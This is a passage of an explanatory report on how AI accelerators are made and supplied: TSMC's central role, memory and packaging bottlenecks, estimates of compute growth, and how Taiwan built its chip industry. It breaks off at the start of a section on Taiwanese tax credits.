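# Chip manufacturing policy in Taiwan and the United States and the supply of AI hardware

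## How AI chips are made and who makes each part

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. American companies design most of the world's accelerators and American data centers use most of them, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Most of its factories, or fabs, are in Taiwan, which the government in Beijing claims as its territory. Taiwan built its chip industry over five decades with considerable state help. The United States is now using subsidies, tax credits and tariffs to bring part of that industry to America.

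TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all AI accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The main exceptions are those of the Chinese company Huawei, which US export rules bar from using TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip fabrication, including phone and computer processors. Taiwan's share is a little lower because TSMC also runs a fab in Arizona. Tung (2026), Taiwan's representative in Singapore, writes in *Taiwan at the Core* that more than 90 percent of TSMC's capacity was in Taiwan in late 2025, along with an even larger share of its advanced output. Together, the two estimates imply that at least four fifths of the world's advanced processors are made in Taiwan.

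### Design

Production starts with design. The four largest accelerator designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, are American companies that own no chip factories (fabs). Their engineers produce design files that describe the chip's physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people. Some AI companies share the design work with Broadcom, an American chip designer, as Google does for its TPU accelerators and OpenAI did for Jalapeño, its first in-house chip.

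Nvidia leads AI chip sales by a wide margin. Voronoi's sponsored graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* attributes 65.5 percent of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025 to Nvidia, about 22 percent to Google, about 5 percent each to AMD and Amazon, and about 3 percent to Huawei. The graphic is not the strongest source, but a report covered by the Taipei Times (2026) gives Nvidia a similar share of 60 percent. Google has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. That growth takes business from Nvidia but not from TSMC, which makes both Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs.

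### The die

A fab works on wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across. Over roughly three months, its machines deposit, pattern and etch dozens of layers on each wafer, building a grid of identical circuits. A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangles, each called a die.

A speck of dust or a slightly misplaced layer can ruin a die. Yield is the share of dies that work, and it greatly affects cost because a fab spends as much on a defective die as on a good one. Large dies have the lowest yields because each covers more of the wafer and is more likely to contain a flaw. Accelerator dies are among the largest made.

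A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes, from older to newer, are N5, N4, N3 and N2, with A16 and A14 to follow. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy for each operation. Node names are labels, not actual measurements in nanometers, so one company's "2-nanometer" process may not match another's. "Leading edge" means the newest nodes in volume production at a given time.

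AI accelerators usually use a manufacturing process a step behind the newest. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use versions of TSMC's 4-nanometer process, according to Epoch AI, while AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use 3-nanometer. On TSMC's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, the company's finance chief said 2-nanometer chips made up 8 percent of wafer revenue, 3-nanometer chips 33 percent, and 5-nanometer chips 28 percent. The 5-nanometer share includes the 4-nanometer process, N4. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) provides a Chinese transcript of the call.

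Lithography puts the pattern on the wafer. A machine projects light from a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, shrinking the image on the way. Finer patterns require shorter wavelengths of light. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, while the older deep-ultraviolet machines use 193 nanometers or longer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines.

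Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, mostly because the technology is difficult and took so long to develop. Air and glass absorb the 13.5-nanometer light the machines use, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off mirrors, which the German firm Zeiss polishes to near-atomic smoothness. To create the light, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns each into a glowing plasma. ASML needed around two decades to make all this reliable enough for a factory, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought ASML shares in 2012 to help pay for it. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese makers of older lithography machines, worked on EUV and gave up. A newcomer would have to repeat ASML's work and find a mirror supplier as capable as Zeiss, all to serve a handful of customers who already have a supplier.

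Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so the country's largest foundry, SMIC, makes its most advanced chips with deep-ultraviolet machines, exposing some layers several times. Tung regards this as a structural constraint on SMIC's yields and costs.

Published figures for Taiwan's lead in fabrication vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) covers foundry revenue at every node. IDC analyst Zeng (2026) uses a broader market that includes chips that integrated manufacturers such as Intel make for themselves. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* shows with 2023 data that estimates of capacity depend on how the analyst defines "advanced".

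| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry revenue, third quarter of 2026 | TSMC 75% | Counterpoint Research |
| Foundry and integrated manufacturers' revenue, 2026 forecast | TSMC 44% | Zeng |
| Capacity at 16/14 nm and below, 2023 | Taiwan 68% | van Gerven |
| Capacity on EUV processes, 2023 | Taiwan 80% | van Gerven |
| Capacity at 6 nm and below, 2029 forecast | Taiwan 61% | Tung |
| Fabrication at 3–5 nm, 2025 | TSMC about 90% | Epoch AI |

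News reports such as Fortune (2026) often say that TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips. That figure is about right for the nodes that accelerators use, but much too high if "advanced chips" is defined more broadly.

### Memory and packaging

Accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies right beside the processor, because slow access to data would limit the processor's speed. Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung had 15 percent a year earlier, so shares of this market shift faster than those in logic chips. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Micron is American, but Tung describes Taiwan as a core base for its HBM production, and in January 2026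 Micron agreed to buy another fab there for $1.8 billion.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory dies so closely that they behave almost like a single chip. Ordinary packaging only puts a die in a protective case with electrical contacts. In TSMC's main advanced method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), machines place the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, then mount the assembly on a base that connects to the circuit board. Epoch AI estimates that this happens about eight weeks after the fab makes the processor die and about eight weeks before the accelerator ships.

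TSMC essentially controls CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. That capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, and Zeng reports a target of 125,000 for 2026. The packages are also getting larger. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the October call that the company mass-produces packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that he believed no other company could. Wei has an interest in making that claim, but the order books also suggest it is true.

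Packaging also ties customers to TSMC's fabs. A 2025 opinion piece in Semiconductor Engineering argued that TSMC has to make every active die in such a package except the memory, to protect yield. Accelerators depend on packaging far more than phones do. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other logic dies went into phones, computers and ordinary servers.

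Taiwan's share of all chip packaging and testing is much smaller, about 48 percent in 2025 according to a projection Tung cites. That figure includes many cheap chips that don't need packaging like CoWoS.

### The server

A finished accelerator still has to be assembled into a server with a circuit board, other processors, networking, power and cooling. Taiwanese companies also do most of this assembly. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most AI servers, Tom's Hardware reports. A typical server holds eight accelerators costing about $50,000 each, and Nvidia's rack-sized systems hold 72. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform has 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

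Business Sweden's *Taiwan's Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm* puts Taiwan's share of AI server production at over 90 percent. That figure probably counts servers made by Taiwanese companies wherever they assemble them, since Foxconn and its rivals also have assembly plants in Mexico and the United States. Taiwan itself supplied 36 percent of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5 percent, and Mexico was ahead in the second quarter, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* (2026). Server assembly has moved abroad more easily than any other step in the chain. China supplied 60 percent of US computer equipment imports in 2017 and 2 percent in the first half of 2026.

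### Why so few companies remain

In the early 2000s some two dozen companies made leading-edge chips, but cost drove most of them out. TSMC puts the investment in its first three Arizona fabs at $65 billion, or nearly $22 billion each. The fab it is building in Dresden with three European partners, for much older nodes, costs about €10 billion. Samsung's foundry business, the next largest after TSMC's, had revenue of $3.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against TSMC's $40.2 billion, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion company-wide in 2026, which is more than four years of Samsung's foundry revenue at that quarter's rate.

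High order volume also helps a foundry improve its yield. Yield on a new node starts low and rises as engineers run wafers and trace the causes of defects, so the foundry with the most orders learns fastest and can offer the next customer more working dies per wafer. Counterpoint Research considers better yield on Samsung's 2-nanometer process the key to winning advanced orders, but Samsung needs orders to improve its yield. Customers also cannot switch foundries quickly, because they fix most designs one to three years ahead and fit them to one foundry's process.

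Trust also matters, because a designer has to give the manufacturer the plans for its next product. Since its founding in 1987, TSMC has sold no chips of its own that might compete with its customers' products. Samsung, by contrast, sells phones and phone processors, and Intel sells server processors that compete with those of AMD and, increasingly, Nvidia. Wei lists customer trust among TSMC's main strengths, alongside technology, manufacturing and capacity.

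Trust cannot fully explain TSMC's lead. GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC are also foundries without products of their own, and both stopped pursuing the newest nodes in 2018 because it cost too much. Access to machines also explains little outside China, since ASML sells EUV equipment to Samsung and Intel too. TSMC does not plan to use ASML's newest type, High-NA EUV, until 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. TSMC's rivals seem to lack the combination of enough money to build, enough orders to learn from, and customers with no reason to distrust them.

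Samsung and Intel are still competing with TSMC to make the most advanced chips. Both had 2-nanometer-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Tung cites a forecast by ITRI, Taiwan's state-backed industrial research institute, that gives TSMC 53 percent of 2-nanometer capacity in 2029, Samsung 19 percent, and Intel 12 percent. The remaining 16 percent goes to Rapidus, a young Japanese company with government backing. The forecast assumes that every company builds what it has announced, which is optimistic, especially for Rapidus. SMIC, the fifth contender, is further behind and has no EUV machines.

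### Where a chip comes from

An AI chip can be designed, manufactured and packaged in different places. Nvidia designs its Blackwell GPUs in the United States. TSMC can make the dies in Taiwan or in Phoenix, where its first fab makes 4-nanometer chips for Nvidia and others. But at the end of 2025 all of TSMC's advanced packaging plants were in Taiwan, so a die made in Phoenix still had to be shipped there before TSMC could package it with its memory. Claims that an AI chip is "American-made" often refer only to its design or its die.

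Trade statistics also obscure where AI chips are made. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the customs code for GPUs shows far fewer US imports than Nvidia's production at TSMC would imply, probably because many GPUs arrive inside graphics cards or servers. A Taiwanese die in a server from Mexico can thus be counted as part of a Mexican computer. A new fab in Arizona changes where the die is made but not the rest of the supply chain, which is one reason TSMC's plans there now include packaging plants.

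## How factory output turns into AI computing power

The number of accelerators the industry can make in a year depends on the supply of working processor dies, CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Every accelerator needs all three, so the scarcest one limits the total. Electricity and data-center space then limit how many finished accelerators can run.

### From a wafer to accelerators

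A wafer is round and dies are rectangular, so some silicon at the edge always goes to waste. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

N = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, and it matters more for large dies. For a 100 mm² phone processor on a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives about 640 dies, with 9 percent lost at the edge. For an 800 mm² accelerator die it gives 64, with 27 percent lost.

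An area of 800 mm² is realistic. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints*, a study of the 2023 shortage, gives 814 mm² for Nvidia's H100, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The formula slightly overestimates the count because it includes the outer 3 millimeters of the wafer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components leaves out this edge, which would lower the count to about 61.

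Some of those dies will have defects. The simplest yield model assumes that defects land at random, with an average of D per unit of area. The chance that a die has none is then

Y = e^(−AD)

Foundries keep their defect densities secret, so this example assumes 0.1 defects per square centimeter. At that density, 90 percent of phone processors would be flawless, but only 45 percent of accelerator dies would be.

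Designers can salvage many flawed accelerator dies. Each die holds many copies of the same processing block, so they can switch off the faulty blocks and still sell the die. The full H100 design has 144 such blocks, and the main version uses 132. Suppose 80 percent of dies are usable after salvage. Epoch AI puts typical yields at advanced nodes between 50 and 85 percent, so 80 percent is on the optimistic side for a die this big.

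Nvidia's Blackwell generation puts two large dies in each accelerator. On these assumptions, a wafer gives 51 usable dies, enough for about 25 accelerators. A foundry that runs 20,000 such wafers a month would make enough dies for about 6 million accelerators a year. If only half the dies were usable, the same wafers would make enough for fewer than 4 million. Packaging loses another 1 to 5 percent in the older CoWoS variant that Nvidia used for its Hopper generation, and somewhat more in the newer one for Blackwell.

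The 20,000 wafers are also an assumption, but a realistic one. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 7.4 percent of the supply of advanced logic wafers in 2025. That works out to 21,000 to 24,000 wafers a month, depending on whether the total supply includes TSMC's competitors.

The silicon accounts for little of an AI accelerator's price. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $18,500 for a 4-nanometer wafer, the processor dies in each accelerator cost about $740. Blackwell GPUs sell for roughly $33,000 to $42,000 in Nvidia's large systems, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate data on chip sales. A company with such a large gap between die cost and selling price can easily outbid a phone maker for wafers.

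### The smallest of the three limits

Six million accelerators also need packaging and memory. Two 800 mm² dies and eight HBM stacks of 11 by 11 millimeters cover about 2,600 mm², so 14 packages fit on each packaging wafer, according to the dies-per-wafer formula. Nvidia's B300, the later Blackwell version, has 288 gigabytes of HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, in the middle of Epoch AI's reported range, that memory costs about $4,300 per accelerator.

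The table compares these needs with world supply in 2025. The supply figures come from Epoch AI's component estimates, and the other figures are calculated from the assumptions above.

| Component | Needed for 6 million accelerators | World supply, 2025 | Accelerators the whole supply could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 240,000 | 3.8 million | 95 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 430,000 | 640,000 | 9 million |
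| HBM | $26 billion | $35 billion | 8 million |

Memory supply limits accelerator output in this example, and packaging capacity is almost as tight. The capacity to make processor dies is far from being a limit, even though other products use most of it. A new fab that made only processor dies would not have increased the world's accelerator output in 2025 unless packaging capacity and memory supply had also grown. This matters for American policy, which has put its largest sums into fabs for processor dies.

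All three supply figures are estimates. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's published revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up the result to account for TSMC's roughly 90 percent share. Its 2025 estimates for 3-nanometer wafers are 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the packaging figure is interpolated linearly between analysts' year-end numbers. For HBM, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share. This method is the least reliable of the three for quarterly figures, and because it measures memory in dollars, a price rise can look like extra supply. The annual totals are more reliable, since Micron and Goldman Sachs have published nearly the same ones.

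### Which supply ran short, year by year

| Year | CoWoS capacity at year-end (wafers a month) | HBM market | Main limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | not estimated | Packaging and HBM |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | $18 billion | Packaging |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | $35 billion | Packaging until spring, then HBM |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 (forecast) | not estimated | HBM, with logic tightening |

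Epoch AI collected the capacity figures from trade publications. The 2026 forecast is lower than the 125,000 target that IDC analyst Zeng reported.

Demand for Nvidia's H100 jumped in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT, and the supply of packaging and memory could not keep up. Each H100 needed six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis expected the H100 to stay sold out into early 2024, even though Nvidia was preparing to ship more than 400,000 a quarter.

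Packaging remained the problem through 2024. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98 percent of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of that year and 99 percent in the next, by Epoch AI's estimate, but only about two thirds of the HBM. TSMC then added packaging lines quickly, and from the second quarter of 2025 the four companies' share of CoWoS settled between 83 and 86 percent. (This quarterly model gives 87 percent for the whole year, a little below Epoch AI's simpler annual estimate.)

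By contrast, the four designers' share of HBM rose from about 85 percent at the start of 2025 to 97 percent at the end, mainly because newer chips use more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288, so the company's need for memory grew much faster than its unit sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $8.4 billion of HBM in 2024 and $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market only doubled. HBM made up 60 percent of the four designers' component costs in 2025, and logic made up 13 percent.

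The shortage would have been worse if China had still been buying. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before American export controls ended that trade. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes part of the American designers' larger share in 2025 to the loss of those buyers. More than a third of the HBM supply in late 2024 could not be attributed to any of the four American designers. The reported Chinese stockpiling accounts for a good part of that gap, which gives some reason to trust the estimates.

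By May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold all they could produce, and Epoch AI reported that the memory bottleneck would probably last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Buyers don't normally finance their suppliers' equipment, so the offers suggest that these customers were limited by the supply of memory rather than by their budgets.

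The memory shortage also affects other products, because manufacturers divide their factory capacity between HBM and ordinary memory. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said higher component prices were still hurting consumer markets, according to 张's transcript. Wei did not single out memory, though it is the obvious candidate.

Processor dies had also become harder to get by then. In 2024 and 2025, accelerator designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, so Epoch AI calls the supply of these dies a softer constraint. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometer process, which is also heavily used for phone and computer chips. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it has reached its target, but it is now building several more 3-nanometer fabs and converting 5-nanometer equipment to the newer process.

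Reports of the October call differ slightly on the supply outlook. The Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) says that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. The Chinese report *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) says that Wei called the gap between demand and supply still large and said it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow. Both can be true if customers keep raising their requests while TSMC expands.

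Packaging capacity also remains tight. In the newsletter *AI*, Parekh cites an estimate by the analyst Handel Jones that CoWoS output is about 30 percent short of demand. The estimate comes without a method, and the amount customers want to buy is less certain than the amount they use. Still, Epoch AI's component figures stop at the end of 2025, so the ranking for 2026 depends mostly on what suppliers and analysts say and could be wrong.

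### How much AI computing power exists

Accelerators differ too much in performance for a simple count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak rate at which an H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind that AI models commonly use. According to Epoch AI, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation.

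Quarterly sales lead to a similar estimate. According to figures charted by Voronoi, Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. That was 65.5 percent of the market, so total sales for the quarter were about 4.5 million. If sales had always grown at their recent pace, the cumulative total through that quarter would be about 22 million. Growth was faster in 2023, so the actual total should be a little lower.

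Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023, as the H100 arrived, the factor was roughly six. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

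Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a faster growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022. That estimate covers the total stock and includes the surge of 2023. The newer estimate counts only additions since 2024 and is the better guide to the present. If sales stayed on the newer trend, the total sold passed 40 million H100-equivalents around September 2026.

Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 800,000 chips, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026). If worldwide sales followed the general trend, they would have been about 9 million H100-equivalents that quarter. Google's share would then be about 22 percent, the same as in late 2025, even though its shipments doubled.

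The figures are more reliable for some chip designers than for others. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using comments from earnings calls, and divides by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million and 2.5 million. An error of 15 percent on the newest generation is reasonable for an outside estimate, but it is larger than AMD's or Amazon's entire share of the market.

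Google doesn't publish chip counts, so Epoch AI estimates them from Broadcom's AI revenue. It subtracts revenue from other customers and networking equipment, then divides by a chip price estimated from production costs and a guessed profit margin. Amazon has disclosed some volumes for one of its chips. The Huawei figures combine outside analysts' estimates. The order of the leading companies is not in doubt, but a difference of one or two percentage points in a smaller company's share means little.

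H100-equivalents also miss part of the progress, because they measure peak arithmetic speed and not useful work. Memory capacity, memory speed and networking matter a lot when a data center runs trained models for users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. So a bottleneck in HBM reduces the number of units made, but each unit with more HBM also does more useful work.

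Growth of 2.5 times a year is far faster than TSMC's overall expansion. 박 reports that the company told analysts its total capacity has historically risen by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year. Accelerator production has grown faster because it uses the newest nodes, where capacity grows faster, and because it has taken a larger share of that capacity. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the four American designers used about 7 percent of some 2.5 million advanced wafers in 2024 and 10 percent of 3.8 million in 2025, so their wafer use a little more than doubled. New computing power rose 2.7 times over the same period, according to Epoch AI, so most of the increase seems to have come from more silicon and a smaller part from better designs.

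The number of advanced wafers used for AI accelerators cannot keep doubling each year for very long. If it did while total output of those wafers grew much more slowly, accelerators would use most of the world's supply by 2028 or 2029. Well before then, AI companies would be bidding for wafers against each other as well as against phone makers.

### Electricity and data-center space

A finished accelerator needs a powered rack before it can be used. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so the 6 million accelerators in the worked example would need almost 11 gigawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power demand.

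At the end of 2025, buyers had paid for 4 million H100-equivalents that they had not yet switched on. That is a little less than one quarter's sales, and ordinary delivery, installation and testing could explain a gap of that size. The gap is therefore weak evidence that electricity was the limit worldwide, though individual sites may well have waited for a grid connection.

Most of the electricity for new AI hardware has to come from the American grid. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

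### From spending to chips

TSMC's investment budget of $60–64 billion for 2026 will mostly affect the supply of accelerators in 2028 and later. The company has almost 20 factories under construction. It plans 13 plants in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging in the coming years, and five or six abroad. TSMC reports a cost of nearly $22 billion per fab in Arizona. At that cost, a year's budget would pay for fewer than three fabs, so the company has to spread its spending on each factory over several years.

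The schedule for 3-nanometer chips illustrates the delays. On the October call, TSMC announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with production to start in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, a fast schedule in a place where the company already has staff, suppliers and other fabs. In Arizona, workers were installing equipment in a finished building, and production should start in the third quarter of 2027, so installing equipment alone takes most of a year. A second fab in Japan should follow in 2028.

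The first wafer spends about three months in the fab. Epoch AI assumes another ten weeks between a finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator, for testing, packaging and assembly. Accelerators from a fab that starts production in early 2028 will therefore reach the market that summer at the earliest. Large volumes come later, once yield has risen.

TSMC can raise output without waiting for new fabs by moving work between nodes, getting more wafers out of existing fabs, and converting older equipment, as it is doing with its 5-nanometer lines. Packaging lines also take less time to build than fabs. CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, while any fab decided on at the start of that period had little time to contribute.

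These investments already depend heavily on AI. According to 张's transcript, high-performance computing accounted for 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones for 21 percent. The high-performance computing category also includes networking chips and processors for personal computers and ordinary servers, so AI's share is smaller than the 68 percent that many reports attribute to it.

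TSMC expects to spend much more in 2026–2028 than in the three years before, but it would not give a figure for 2027. Analysts expect $75 billion on average, with UBS as high as $90 billion, according to 张.

### The risk of building too much

A fab that TSMC starts now will open in 2028, so the company has to forecast demand for that year, and much of the fab's cost is fixed once the building and equipment are in place. Memory makers' forecasts proved too high when sales of phones and computers fell, and they lost billions of dollars in 2023. An AI slump could be sharper because so few companies buy AI chips.

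Those buyers are also running out of their own cash. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow more or draw on their cash reserves to build more data centers. Smaller companies that rent out AI computing already rely on debt. In October 2026, a social media post about the debts of one of them, CoreWeave, helped set off a fall in AI shares (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*). Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix fell more than 8 percent, and TSMC's fell 2 percent on the day it announced a 69 percent rise in profit.

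An analyst on the October call asked how TSMC guards against overbuilding. The company answered that it plans capacity with its customers and with their customers, the cloud companies, and compares those plans with its own estimate of the market rather than simply adding up orders. It looks at the cloud companies' spending, finances, construction and power supply, 박 reports, and has sent its own teams to check on data centers and electricity in the United States. Wei described the findings as good. TSMC still estimates that demand exceeds what it can supply.

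The site visits are useful because customers in a shortage have a reason to order more chips than they need, and a half-built data center without a grid connection would expose an inflated order. But a building with power only shows that the buyer can install the chips. It is harder to check whether people will pay enough for AI services to cover the cost, and TSMC knows no more about that than the cloud companies do. TSMC also has a reason to sound confident because it sells to everyone involved, although it would bear much of the loss if it were wrong.

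Data on use provide better evidence. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, the hardware will stay in use. Its owners could still lose money if the price per token falls faster than use rises, and they would then order less hardware even if every data center were fully used.

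A slump would hit packaging hardest of the three supplies, because CoWoS lines have hardly any customers outside AI. Advanced fabs could make phone and computer processors instead, though those markets could not absorb all the output at today's prices. Memory makers could turn HBM capacity back to ordinary memory, which is scarce. TSMC could survive a bad year or two, because it held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, about twice its investment budget for the year. It could also postpone equipment for fabs still under construction. That would protect its profits, but it would leave the world with fewer chips two years later if demand had recovered by then.

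## How Taiwan built its chip industry and keeps the newest processes at home

TSMC now pays for its fabs out of its own profits, but the Taiwanese government paid for much of what the company needed to get started, including the first process technology, the first trained engineers and nearly half of the starting capital.

### The institute, the license and the park

In the early 1970s Taiwan assembled radios, calculators and televisions for foreign companies, and officials expected to lose this work once wages rose. In 1973 the government merged three state laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) to acquire technology and pass it on to local companies. In February 1974 Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer at the American company RCA, met the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, and a few other officials in a Taipei soy-milk shop. Pan advised them to buy a complete chip process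 from abroad instead of inventing one, and estimated that this would cost about $10 million over four years.

ITRI licensed a chipmaking process from RCA in 1976 for about $3.5 million. The process, with features of 7 micrometers, was already behind the leading edge, but the deal also included training. About 40 young engineers went to RCA's American plants to learn everything from circuit design to cost accounting. ITRI opened a pilot plant in 1977 to make chips for electronic watches, and within months its yield was higher than RCA's. The process soon became obsolete, but several of the trainees went on to senior posts at ITRI, TSMC and the chip designer MediaTek.

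Hsinchu Science Park opened in December 1980 beside ITRI and two engineering universities. Companies there leased prepared land from the state, imported machinery duty-free and paid no income tax for five years. A fab needs steady electricity, a lot of water and fast customs clearance, which a new company would have struggled to arrange on its own. The park also offered housing and a bilingual school to Taiwanese engineers returning from California.

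ITRI's first chip company, United Microelectronics (UMC), moved into the park with ITRI's process and some of ITRI's staff. UMC designed and sold its own chips. Returning engineers had also founded small design firms that owned no fabs and paid Japanese and Korean companies to make their chips.

In 1985 the government recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run ITRI, and soon asked him for a plan for another chip company. Chang thought Taiwan was weak in design, marketing and patents, and that manufacturing was its only possible strength. So the new company, TSMC, would make only chips designed by other companies. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest. The Dutch electronics company Philips put in about $58 million, along with process technology and the protection of its patents, for 27.5 percent of the shares. The government's development fund took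 48.3 percent. Wealthy Taiwanese families and their companies took most of the rest, some only after officials pressed them. TSMC started work in February 1987 in a fab leased from ITRI, with more than a hundred of ITRI's engineers.

### Whether policy made the difference

TSMC's success alone cannot show that the policy caused it. Three other companies had similar state help and ended up far behind.

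| Company | Founded | State help | Business | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 1987 | ITRI staff and fab, state capital | Foundry from the start | Largest foundry |
| UMC | 1980 | ITRI staff and process, state capital | Own chips, foundry from 1995 | Gave up the newest nodes in 2018 |
| Vanguard | 1994 | ITRI staff and process | Memory, later foundry | Makes only older chips |
| Chartered (Singapore) | 1987 | State capital | Foundry | Sold to Abu Dhabi in 2009 |

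UMC and Vanguard had the same institute and park behind them as TSMC, and engineers with similar training. They started with other business models, which seems to have set them back a great deal. Taiwan's other memory makers also did badly, and several needed rescue after prices collapsed in 2008. But the foundry model and government backing weren't enough either, since Chartered had both and could not keep up.

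Timing helped TSMC too. In the 1980s, better design software let small teams design complex chips without working inside a manufacturer, and companies such as Qualcomm (founded in 1985) and Nvidia (1993) later became large customers. A foundry that opened in 1977 would have had hardly any customers, and UMC's foundry business, which effectively opened in 1995, had to win them from TSMC.

TSMC made some of the later decisions itself. Around 2000 it developed its own copper wiring process, while UMC relied on a joint project with IBM and fell behind. After the 2008 financial crisis, Chang raised investment sharply while other chipmakers were cautious.

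The state was probably necessary at the start, since Intel refused to invest and the government had to push local families to do so. The case for crediting the state with TSMC's lead over other foundries is much weaker. Four companies are too few to measure how much each cause contributed, but their histories suggest that a government copying Taiwan's subsidies should not expect another TSMC.

### Tax credits under Article 10-2

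The government's stake in TSMC has since shrunk to about 6 percent. Its main financial support for the industry is now a pair of tax credits in Article 10-2 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which took effect in 2023 and expire at the end of 2029. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025) gives the terms:

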